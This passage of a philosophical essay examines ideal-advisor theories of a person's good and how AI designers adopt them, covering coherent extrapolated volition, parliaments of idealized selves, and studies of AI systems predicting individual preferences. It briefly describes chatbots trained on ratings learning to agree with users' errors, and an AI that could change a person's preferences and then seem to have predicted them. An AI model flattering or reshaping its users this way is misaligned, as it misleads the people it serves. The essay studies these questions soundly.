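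The housewife is a harder case, because obedience matters more to her than the hunger and loneliness it causes. Hawkins suggests that subjectivists should stop requiring a person to accept, from her present point of view, the conditions for judging what is good for her. A life can be bad without seeming bad to the person living it, although a good life must seem good to her. As with Martha's medicine, a healthier life could be better for the housewife because she would appreciate it once she was living it and had values suited to it. In *The subjective intuition*, Hawkins (2010) also argues that subjective theories fail because they aim to honour the individual's evaluative perspective, and that they should restore some features of traditional hedonism.

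This proposal allows more correction, but brings back the problem of Paul, who would value banking once he had become a banker. If the housewife's future approval counts in favour of changing her, Paul's seems to count in favour of his going to business school. Hawkins can reply that the housewife is suffering and her values keep her from appreciating how bad that is, whereas Paul is happy as an artist. The housewife's misery therefore gives a subjectivist some reason to correct her values, but there is no comparable reason to correct the bigot's if he is enjoying his life.

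## Which objections still hold when an AI estimates the idealized self?

An AI system that handles a woman's money, diary and medical appointments acts on her behalf, which makes her its principal. If it does exactly what she asks, it will carry out her mistakes as efficiently as her good ideas. AI designers therefore have the same problem with actual desires that philosophers had. Several have proposed much the same solution, that the AI should work out what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer.

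The designers want good decisions for the person the AI serves, and they don't have to say what being good for her consists of. This makes some objections to ideal-advisor theories much less serious. Others matter at least as much as before, because the designers have to build a way to estimate the idealized self, which philosophers only have to imagine.

### Why designers turned to idealized selves

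Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and he calls this want Fred's volition. Watching Fred choose wouldn't reveal his volition either, since he would choose box A.

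An AI that learns from its principal's approval has a similar weakness. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so the chatbots learn to go along with users' errors.

Designers could instead write a list of what is good for people and program the AI to provide it. In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily, and recommended ideal-preference theories as a promising alternative. Yudkowsky had similarly warned that if human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the programmers list ten, a powerful AI might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, because liberty was not on the list.

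Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would predict what people would wish for under these conditions and act only where those wishes largely cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style account of his later views, gives an example. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would never agree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene over toppings. The article describes CEV as far too difficult a goal for the first highly capable AI.

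Personal CEV applies the same idea to one person. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think an AI might have to at least partly work out each person's volition before it could work out humanity's.

Yudkowsky didn't want to start from separate individuals. He thought a system based on everyone's combined volition could later hand decisions to individuals, but a system built around individuals could never revise its rules for how people affect one another. He also worried about people whose present minds are a poor starting point. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn it into some kind of super-infant. Personal CEV seems better suited to adults who already have fairly developed aims.

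### When the idealized self is only evidence

Personal CEV is a method for finding out what is good for someone, so by Muehlhauser and crazy88's standard it only needs to be reasonably accurate. A method may still be the best one available even if it gives an absurd result for one unusual life, though the same result might refute a definition.

This largely answers Enoch's objection, because a designer who treats the idealized self as evidence can improve it for the same reason people clean a watch, which is to make it more accurate. Gaps also matter less, because an AI that can't tell whether law or teaching would suit a woman better can still warn her about a fraudulent employer. If it only has to help her choose between two flats, it doesn't need to know what all her possible lives would be like.

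But somebody has to be able to carry out a method. In a comment on the article by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky gives the example of writing a chess program. It is useful to define a good move as one that leads to a position that counts as won under a checkable rule, because the program can then search for such moves, even if no computer can search far enough to find the best one. An instruction to make wise moves that it won't regret is no use to the program. Yudkowsky likes ideal-advisor theories because they seem to offer something similar to the checkable rule for human values. A designer could take a model of how a person makes decisions, add knowledge, and run it for longer.

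### Replacing only the beliefs

The simplest version of this keeps the user's values fixed. Suppose a glass holds either water or bleach. The user values drinking water at 1, drinking bleach at −1,000, and leaving the glass alone at 0. She is 99.99 percent sure it holds water. The AI has better information and puts the chance of water at only 1 percent.

| Beliefs used | Chance of water | Expected value of drinking |
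|---|---|---|
| The user's | 99.99% | (0.9999 × 1) + (0.0001 × −1,000) ≈ 0.9 |
| The AI's | 1% | (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × −1,000) ≈ −990 |

She should drink according to her own beliefs, but she should not according to the AI's. The values are the same in both rows, so she has little ground to object that the AI judged her life by values that aren't hers. The AI can reach its conclusion even if it thinks bleach is unlikely. Drinking is worthwhile by her values only if the chance of water is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. If the AI thought there was a 99 percent chance of water, the expected value of drinking would be about −9.

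The calculation assumes that the AI knows her values separately from her beliefs. Yudkowsky states this assumption, but it can be hard to satisfy. A woman who reaches for the glass would make the same movement if she thought it held bleach and wanted to drink bleach. We can dismiss that explanation because we know a great deal about what people want to drink. But suppose she never phones her mother. She may believe her mother doesn't mind, or she may know that her mother minds and not care much. An AI that picked the wrong explanation could "correct" a belief she never held and conclude that she would want to phone every day.

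The difference between the example model and the advice model also matters here. If an AI substitutes its own knowledge for Anna's, it will see no reason for her to look up the film times. This does no harm if it tells her the times, but if she has to manage without its help, it must plan for her not knowing them. Yudkowsky addresses this by giving the idealized version an accurate model of the original person, so that it can predict how that person would react.

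### From correcting facts to changing character

CEV does much more than correct beliefs. An AI could improve its model of a person in three ways, and Yudkowsky gives an example of each.

| What the AI changes | Yudkowsky's phrase | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "knew more" | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B. |
| Deliberation | "thought faster" | Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week, and finds a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. |
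| Character | "more the people we wished we were" | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes he were free of hatred. |

Few of the earlier objections apply when an AI corrects simple facts, such as what is in a box or a glass. More of them apply when the missing fact is what a life would be like. If Sobel was right in 1994, a person can learn some of these facts only by living the life. If Rosati is right, a person may also need a different character to appreciate that life, in which case a designer who meant only to correct facts would also change the person's character.

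An AI could avoid part of this problem by studying thousands of lawyers who became teachers and predicting how a similar woman would feel about teaching, without simulating her in the classroom. The forecast could be very useful to her, but if she would be happy as a teacher and is appalled by the idea now, it wouldn't settle which reaction should count.

With longer deliberation, the order of experiences and the way of resolving conflicts start to matter. The person who wants the banana has a fixed aim and, with more thought, finds a better means to it. Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail but wishes she didn't, has to decide between her aims, and after another week's thought she could choose either one. The AI also has to distinguish arguments that persuade people from influences that merely change their minds. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* excludes arguments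 that hack the brain, as rotating spiral patterns might. Nearly everyone would exclude those, and for less obvious cases Arbital's solution is to use the tests that people would themselves endorse for telling the two apart. This doesn't settle the case of the novel that turns altruists into egoists, because its readers would endorse different tests before and after reading it.

Changing a person's character raises the worries about alienation, and Yudkowsky limits the danger by having the AI follow the person's own wishes about what to be like. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and his wish to be rid of hatred would grow stronger over the years, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. The same rule gives attractive results for the two artists who could take medicine for depression. Under it, the AI would count the second Martha's wish to be reliable,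 but wouldn't be allowed to remove the first Martha's love of painting.

The rule of making people more like who they wish to be works badly for people with harmful ideals. The housewife who thinks women should obey men may wish she were more obedient, and Quoyle, who despises himself for being awkward and shy, may wish he were more like his parents. Applying the rule to either of them could strengthen the outlook that keeps them in a miserable life.

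People's ideals also differ more than their everyday choices do. *CEV*, a short essay on the conflict between coherence and extrapolation, argues for this reason that the wish to be a different sort of person will make people disagree more, and that coherence gets harder to achieve the further an AI extrapolates. It suggests first finding out what people agree on, then extrapolating. For a single person, this order has a drawback, since she would have to settle conflicts among her desires before learning facts that might have removed them.

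### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 took their solution to disagreement among idealized selves from a proposal about ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), asked what someone should do if they don't know which moral theory is correct. They can't just choose the act with the highest expected value, because many moral theories deny that people should always maximize expected value. Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

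In the version by Muehlhauser and crazy88, the delegates are versions of one person. The AI simulates the person developing from various ages and along different paths, appoints some of the resulting selves to a parliament, and lets them vote and trade. For example, the informed selves who disagreed about the merchant navy might agree that the woman should go to sea for five years and save most of her pay towards a house. Trading lets each self give way on what it cares about less, which a single vote doesn't allow.

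Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that this model escapes three of Sobel's four objections. The parliament turns many voices into one answer, and the two writers say they would consider themselves better informed about what they valued if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. They argue that the two objections to amnesia no longer apply because no member has to live more than one life. They concede that the parliament may not escape the "better off dead" objection, since being in a parliament might not make a member any less biased against an ordinary life.

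The model avoids the objections to amnesia, but nobody in the parliament can compare the different lives, which is why the idealized self went through them all. The sailor knows life at sea and the teacher knows the classroom, but each may overrate or underrate parts of her own life because she has nothing to compare it with. Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge this problem and say that it might be fatal to a definition. Whether it is fatal to a method depends on whether the members together know enough to reach a good result.

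They mention two further problems. If most of the person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. And if the simulations have to be very accurate, the designers might have obligations to the simulated members. Philosophers don't face the second problem because their advisors are only hypothetical.

### Yudkowsky's replies to Sobel

In comments on the same article, Yudkowsky replied to the four objections. He traces the worry about being better off dead to people's tendency to judge outcomes against what they already have. In experiments, losses typically weigh about two to two and a half times as much as equal gains. Suppose the advisor's existence is worth 100, the actual woman's life 60, and death 0. An advisor that sees her life as a loss of 40 and doubles all losses will score it at −80. If it scores death at a neutral 0, it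 will rank death above her life.

Yudkowsky would fix this by removing the comparison. He argues that the AI has to do this anyway, because comparative judgements are inconsistent and experimenters can use them to lead people into circular preferences. The idealized self would then judge outcomes directly, as 60 against 0, and have an accurate model of how the woman experiences her life.

This deals with one source of the bias, but it may not be the main one, because an advisor that also counted death as a loss would score it at −200 and still prefer that she live. Removing the comparison also doesn't help if the advisor forecasts her life correctly and still looks down on it. Another reader replied that an advisor who found her life so limited should recommend raising her to its own level. That would often be better advice than death, but a computer model of a cleverer woman doesn't show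 how to make the actual woman cleverer, and she might not want to be.

Yudkowsky answers the amnesia objection by saying that his idealized self needn't forget anything, because it examines an abstract model of the lives a person might lead instead of living them in turn. He also denies that people who have led a life are always the best judges of it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was wonderful, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this predictable craving as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to judge the addict's life by his present values, including any value he now places on satisfying desires he may acquire later.

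This answers the case of the contented addict well. But it judges a life by the person's present values, which isn't always attractive. The young man in the monastery would love cooking if he tried it, but this approach counts his future enjoyment only as much as he now cares about acquiring new interests. The housewife's present values may count against any life in which she stops obeying.

Yudkowsky admits that he also hasn't worked out how to learn the idealized self's preferences about conscious experiences without creating a conscious being. He compares this to modelling how things get wet without modelling any water. If Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from experience, a model without experiences may be unable to judge them.

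Yudkowsky considers the parliament the best answer so far to the objection about too many voices, and says there are only as many voices as the available hardware can model. More computing power would let the AI model more selves, but it wouldn't make them agree.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay has a more cautious response to disagreement. He uses "spread" for cases in which the AI can't predict what someone's extrapolated volition would be. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. He proposed that all three should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a person's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand.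 That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

The asymmetry seems sensible for bleach, where someone who heeds a mistaken warning only misses a drink of water. It is less helpful when doing nothing is also a serious choice. If the woman's older selves could veto going to sea and her younger selves could veto staying at home, she would have no permissible option. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make early mistakes too hard to undo.

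### Who picks the members and the voting rule?

A parliament combines the views of the idealized selves, but the result depends on how the designer sets it up. If the designer appoints one self for every year from twenty to ninety, 41 of the 71 members will be fifty or older, enough to keep the young woman ashore by a simple majority. If the designer appoints selves only from the next ten years, she will probably go to sea.

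The voting rule matters as much. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, say the parliamentary approach to ethics is so underspecified that it is largely unclear how such a parliament would behave. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* favours proportional chances voting, under which an option with a third of the votes has a one-in-three chance of winning. It also shows that parliaments with different rules correspond to different existing theories of what to do under moral uncertainty, so choosing a rule also means choosing a theory. When the majority preferences of three selves among three careers form a cycle, proportional chances voting gives each career a one-in-three chance, while voting in rounds lets whoever sets the order decide.

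A rule can also give too much power to an unusual member. Thomas Cederborg found such a flaw in Bostrom's original proposal, according to a note added in 2023 to Arbital's account of CEV. Under that proposal, the delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, will decide everything. Suppose 99 of a woman's 100 idealized selves would give her a life worth 1, but the other despises her and would give her a life worth −100. If talks fail, the expected value of her life is (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01. The 99 would do better to accept a deal that gave her a life worth 0, so the hostile self can demand almost everything in return for not making her miserable. The note concerns a parliament of many people, some of whom want to harm the rest, but someone with Quoyle's opinion of himself might well have a hostile self among his own possible futures.

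Yudkowsky hoped that designers wouldn't have to get such rules right the first time. The initial procedure needs only to be good enough to identify the procedure people would prefer, which can then replace it. He accepted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. This attitude is reasonable if every outcome is good, but it offers little reassurance to Paul, the artist, if one starting point leads to a procedure that would make him a contented banker and another to one that would keep him an artist.

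### Can an estimate be wrong if there is no right answer?

Muehlhauser and crazy88 allow personal CEV to be somewhat inaccurate. But an estimate can be inaccurate only if there is something it should match, and it isn't obvious what this one should match. For example, if a woman's idealized selves disagree about whether she should be a lawyer, an AI that recommends law may not be mistaken.

One solution is that some things are good for her regardless of what any idealized self would want. A hedonist, for example, could say that the AI is estimating how much pleasure each career would bring her. The estimate then has a definite target, and the idealized self is one source of evidence among others. The AI might do better to look at how happy lawyers and teachers are. Subjectivists can't accept this solution, because it makes her good independent of her attitudes.

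In Arbital's account of extrapolated volition as a moral theory, the target of the AI's estimate does depend on a person's mind. The account concerns what is right in general, but the same idea could apply to personal good. Arbital compares judging what is right with counting apples. Someone can miscount six apples on a table, and taking a pill that makes them see seven won't add another. Arbital treats what is right as the result of a complicated calculation that a person's present mind specifies but can't complete. A pill that made someone approve of murder wouldn't make murder right, because it would only lead them to carry out a different calculation. An AI that could think far longer than we can might therefore tell us something true about what is right, just as it might tell us how many grains of sand are on a beach.

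This explains how a subjectivist estimate could be wrong, as long as the person's mind specifies a single calculation. Counting apples meets that condition because everyone who can count agrees on what to do next. Harriet hasn't settled whether to give more weight to her stronger desires or to the ones she approves of, so her present mind may be compatible with several calculations that give different results.

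An AI could still be right or wrong about how a person's idealized selves disagree. Suppose it reports a 60 percent chance that a woman's informed self would choose law. This might mean that there is one answer and the AI isn't sure what it is, in which case more information about her should move the figure towards 0 or 100. Or it might mean that 60 percent of her plausible informed selves would choose law, in which case the figure could stay at 60 however much the AI learned. Yudkowsky's "spread" covers both cases, but they call for different advice, because she might wait while the AI finds out more in the first case, whereas waiting won't help in the second. Even the second figure depends on someone's decision about which selves are plausible and how to count them.

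Much useful help doesn't require a complete ranking. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but a helper could offer all three and see which the person picks, find out which they enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Giving a vegetarian pepperoni because they would like the taste would clearly be unhelpful. So there are right and wrong ways to help this person even though there is no fact about which topping they prefer overall. The same is probably true of most everyday requests. It is less true of a choice between law and teaching, where offering both and seeing which she picks would not help her decide.

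### Asking a model to do what someone would have wanted

Language models have made it possible to state this kind of goal in ordinary words. In *Alignment*, Trott proposes telling a very capable model to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted it to do. The instruction refers to the person as they were before any superintelligent AI existed, so the model can't make its task easier by changing what they want. Trott expects more capable models to understand the intended meaning better, and so not to starve people or turn them into paperclips. Such a model would let someone switch it off only if it thought the chosen person would have wanted that.

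One reader told Trott that this was CEV for a single person. Another objected that a model trained only to predict internet text would continue the instruction as a typical web page might, perhaps with a story about an obedient AI. Developers can reduce that problem by training models to follow instructions, but the model still has to interpret this one. Trott doesn't specify whether "a while" means an afternoon or a century, or what the person reads during that time and in what order.

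A third reader collected earlier criticisms of CEV, several of which apply here. One critic pointed out that someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they come to trust it. Wei Dai argued that people given different experiences end up with different values. Richard Ngo added that there is no standard way to make a human more intelligent, so whoever does it has to make arbitrary choices. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Even if a model understood Trott's words perfectly, they might fit several incompatible answers.

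The vagueness of "a while" may have an advantage, however. Another of Trott's readers guessed that results are fairly consistent under moderate extrapolation, for example to someone twice as intelligent who thinks ten times as long with ten times the information. Going much further might lead to many different conclusions. If so, an AI would do better to stop early than to seek a final answer that doesn't exist. A philosopher who defined a person's good by that stopping point would have to explain why it was ten times as long and not eleven, but a practical method could use either.

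Kazeev and Phan object that CEV depends on solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would have AI systems help people within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever anyone's extrapolated self might want. For example, the AI shouldn't exaggerate how well a treatment works to keep a patient taking it, even if the patient might be glad of this on reflection. Such limits prevent some of the harm a bad estimate could cause, but they don't help an AI choose between two honest and lawful recommendations, such as careers in law and teaching.

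*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes a version in which the AI supplies accurate information and valid inferences and works out the best plan for the user's values, but only the user may change those values. The user and the AI can discuss them, provided each is about equally likely to change the other's mind. This AI wouldn't replace the first Martha with a version of her that cares less about painting. It could still influence her, because it has to decide which facts to mention first. Even if the AI told the altruist only the truth, what she came to value could depend on whether it recommended the novel before or after her years in the hospice.

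## How well can present AI systems tell what a person would want on reflection?

An AI's estimate of what someone would want on reflection is hard to check. If a woman is choosing between law and teaching, for example, nobody can ask a fully informed version of her which she would prefer. Researchers therefore test AI systems against something they can observe, which they hope is a close enough substitute.

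### What researchers measure instead

Studies most often test whether a system can predict choices that a person has made but the system hasn't seen, as a substitute for what the person would want on reflection. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries and wrote a description of their preferences. One AI agent worked from the description and another from the person's past choices, and the researchers scored both on 13 new pairs of lotteries. This kind of test has a clear right answer, which is what the person actually chose. If someone chooses a lottery because they misjudged the odds, an agent has to predict that mistake to score the point, and would lose it by correctly working out what the person would choose if fully informed.

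Researchers can't rely on just asking people what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people who regularly handle email at work compared pairs of emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft. The effort of writing the email predicted their choices, but its urgency barely did. The participants' own accounts of their preferences were a poor guide to what they chose.

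A second substitute is what people say after someone has helped them reflect. This seems closer to idealization, but whoever guides the reflection can influence what people conclude. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them in case they became unable to. As they worked through five scenarios, nine of them revised at least one preference. One participant lowered two ratings, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome. The scenarios may have taught this person what resuscitation is like, or may just have made its unpleasant side vivid. Other scenarios might have had the opposite effect.

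Researchers can also wait and ask people whether they are glad of what they did. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by their preferences at the end. The result depends on which end point is chosen. A woman who goes to sea might be delighted with her choice after one year but regret it after ten.

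Advice can also cause the later approval that is supposed to show it was right. If an AI talked Paul, the struggling artist, into going to business school, he would probably thank it once he was a banker. The AI would then seem to have predicted his considered preferences, when in fact it had changed them.

### Learning a person's values from a dialogue

Developers often train an AI agent with a reward model, which scores the agent's behaviour. They usually build a single model from many people's pooled feedback. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) instead built a separate model for each person, after a conversation meant to help that person work out what they valued.

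In the first of two studies, 21 participants judged whether an agent behaved respectfully as it gathered apples on a small grid, where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features the person was going by and suggested others to consider. The person replied and could revise their definition of respect. A language model given the whole conversation then predicted how the person would label new examples. In the second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm one group or another.

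The researchers compared this method with a similar one that used people's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on the participants' labels.

| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
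| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the language model's predictions in both studies, but the second had only nine participants, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. The results for respect show why a personal model can be useful. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, only one pair used the same set, and the pooled network did no better than guessing. They agreed more about the car, and there a simple network easily beat the dialogue once it had enough examples, though the dialogue needs only a handful.

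The comparison may overstate the benefit of the dialogue, however, because participants labelled the test examples after it. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. The model with the dialogue therefore had a record of the conversation that had helped form the views it was predicting, while the other model did not. The study would have been more informative if some participants had labelled the examples without any dialogue, or again a month later.

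Blair and colleagues come closer than most researchers to predicting what an improved self would think, but the improvement consisted of only about fifteen minutes of guided thought. Participants did not learn what a different life would be like, and they considered how an apple-picking agent should behave, not what would be good for them.

### Sharing someone's reasons but not their decision

An idealized self is supposed to start from the person's own concerns, but may disagree with the person about what to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want an AI advisor that does the same. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

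For someone who ranked caring for others above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that person's values favoured. Three AI advisors then gave different replies:

- **Same decision, same values:** go, because being there shows your friend that you care.
- **Same decision, other values:** go, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- **Other decision, same values:** stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

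Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the option they had rejected 40 percent of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29 percent of the time.

One explanation is that people find advice more useful when it draws a conclusion from their values that they hadn't considered. That would be encouraging for ideal-advisor theories. But the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured. Someone who cares more about friends than about success might still want to skip this particular party, and an advisor that told them to skip it would have been counted as disagreeing with them when it agreed.

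The preference faded when participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks, and many preferred no advisor at all. They declined an advisor in 12 percent of cases when it would only give advice, on matters such as an apology or screening job applicants, and in 38 percent when it would act for them in the same situations. They declined one in 27 percent of cases when it would draft messages to friends, but those cases involved different situations. All these choices were hypothetical, and people might be more or less cautious with real ones.

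Participants with stronger preferences between competing values were also more likely to refuse help. The third with the weakest preferences turned down a drafted message 16 percent of the time, and the third with the strongest did so 41 percent of the time. This fits the suggestion that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to an idealized self. Park and colleagues measured which advisors appeal to people, so their results don't show whether any of the three advisors would have predicted what a participant would want on reflection. The results do suggest that an AI could describe someone's values correctly and still not have their permission to act on them.

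### Imitating the actual person

A larger body of work tries to predict what particular people would say as they are now. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small language model to write the next message in a conversation as a given user would. A second model compared each attempt with the user's real message and rated which the user had more likely written. The small model earned a higher reward the harder its message was to distinguish from the real one.

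The researchers then showed people a user's earlier messages along with one real and one simulated reply. These judges took the simulated reply for the real one 57 percent of the time in chats with AI systems and 50 percent of the time in Reddit discussions, so they couldn't reliably pick out the real user in either. But in one version of the chat test, a language model compared the content of the simulated and real replies and gave them an average similarity score of only about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simulated reply can sound like a person without matching the content of what they say.

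The simulator predicts the actual self, including its bad temper and mistakes. A simulated Quoyle would be convincing only if it expressed the self-contempt he feels. To learn what Quoyle would think if he had more self-respect, someone would have to change the simulation, and strangers who had read his messages couldn't tell whether the change was right.

Surveys give a stricter test, because the answers are easy to compare. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* why figures like this can mislead. If most people rate jazz at about 60 out of 100, a model that guesses 60 for everyone will usually be fairly close without having learned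 anything about any individual.

Researchers subtracted the average answer to each question and measured how well language models predicted the remainder, which is how each person's answer differed from the average. Across four public datasets, the models' predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of this variation. In all four, guessing the average for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

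Some of the variation is unpredictable noise, since people answer differently from one month to the next. But in one dataset, where about 2,000 people had answered some of the same questions twice, 61 percent of the variation persisted. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The language model recovered about a tenth of these stable, question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent.

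More information about a person helped a little. In another dataset, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1 percent with no description to 2.2 percent with demographic facts and 4.4 percent with a full record of earlier surveys. Training on human answers made predictions of these specific differences worse in both cases that Ahn and colleagues examined. They tested models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

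Political preferences seem to be easier to predict. Ahn and colleagues found that predictions were much better for questions about which policies people support than for other questions. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), fine-tuned models predicted which proposals from two Brazilian presidential candidates people would prefer, and did better than a rule based only on political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. But such a rule ignores most of the differences between two left-wing voters. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) compared language models with a harder baseline, a simple weighted sum of the things each person cared about. The models didn't predict people's choices any better than this baseline, even with access to their written explanations.

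Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built simulations of people from their past survey answers and tested how well the simulations predicted those people's later answers. The simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare responses. This is a serious limitation for an AI that serves one person. The mathematician who wants to count blades of grass is an extreme case, but a woman choosing between law and teaching also needs to know how she differs from the average lawyer.

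### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want, and usually ask relatives instead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that even close relatives' guesses are rarely more than 68 percent accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says they are no better than chance. A system that was right 65 percent of the time would clearly improve on relatives if they do no better than chance, but might be less accurate than them if they are right up to 68 percent of the time.

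In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 could predict choices between treatments with about 70 percent accuracy from a sample of earlier choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten and then levelled off. Gonzalez, Engelhard and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that results of about 70 percent concern average choices among patients with similar preferences. Such results don't show whether a model can predict an unusual patient's choice, and surveys have the same limit.

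A more ambitious proposal is the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on data about one patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends it as a way to match care to the values and preferences a patient held when last able to decide. Its target is therefore the patient's actual former self. If Harsanyi's pneumonia patient lost consciousness, a perfect predictor of his choice would recommend the medicine he wrongly thought was better. Doctors could instead use the predictor only to identify his values and supply the medical facts themselves, but then it would have to separate what he wanted from what he believed.

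Another paper is titled *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Its objection is convincing when a patient has written clearly about life on a ventilator, because her family can read what she wrote, or when she has left only work emails and shopping lists, because a model has little to learn from them. It is less convincing for patients in between, whose views a model might infer from thousands of messages that no relative has time to read.

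NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a prototype that shows users the values behind each recommendation, and reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and the system. If participants saw the recommendation before giving their own answers, it may have produced some of that agreement. Even a correct record of someone's wishes can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30 percent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to foresee.

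### When a prediction changes the person

Some systems let people talk to a simulated version of themselves. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28, each facing a real decision, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. A control group imagined the future without help. The others spoke with an avatar that had their face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of their voice. It talked as if it had lived the life in question.

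People who met only the doctor moved towards medicine, and people who met only the engineer moved towards engineering. Among those who met both, some moved towards medicine and others towards engineering. A third group of avatars represented an option the system had generated from the person's goals, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. More people adopted such an option than in the control group.

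The last result could be valuable, since people often overlook lives that would suit them. But a language model invented the avatars' memories of these lives from a questionnaire about the participant's hopes, and the researchers describe the avatars as simulations, not prophecies. Showing someone a single future self also leaves out the views of the other people they could become.

In a related experiment, *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people talked for about seven minutes with either a simulated future self or a neutral chatbot. The future self made people feel more connected to their future, whether it communicated by text, voice or video. People who found it more persuasive tended to feel more connected. A stronger connection may help someone save for retirement, but an inaccurate future self could be just as persuasive.

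An AI can influence a choice without making an argument. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes, one containing a dollar and the other either three dollars or nothing. They could take both boxes or only the uncertain one. The researchers told them, falsely, that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put the three dollars in only if it expected them to leave the certain dollar. Since nothing they did could change the contents, taking both boxes would always pay a dollar more. Yet 41 percent left the dollar, compared with 26 percent of those who believed that a random wheel had filled the box.

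In a further experiment, 201 people played five rounds. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half, that they would take one. Its predictions never changed, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because people in the first group kept finding the uncertain box empty and learned to take both. Someone who saw only the accuracy could wrongly conclude that the AI had learned to predict people better.

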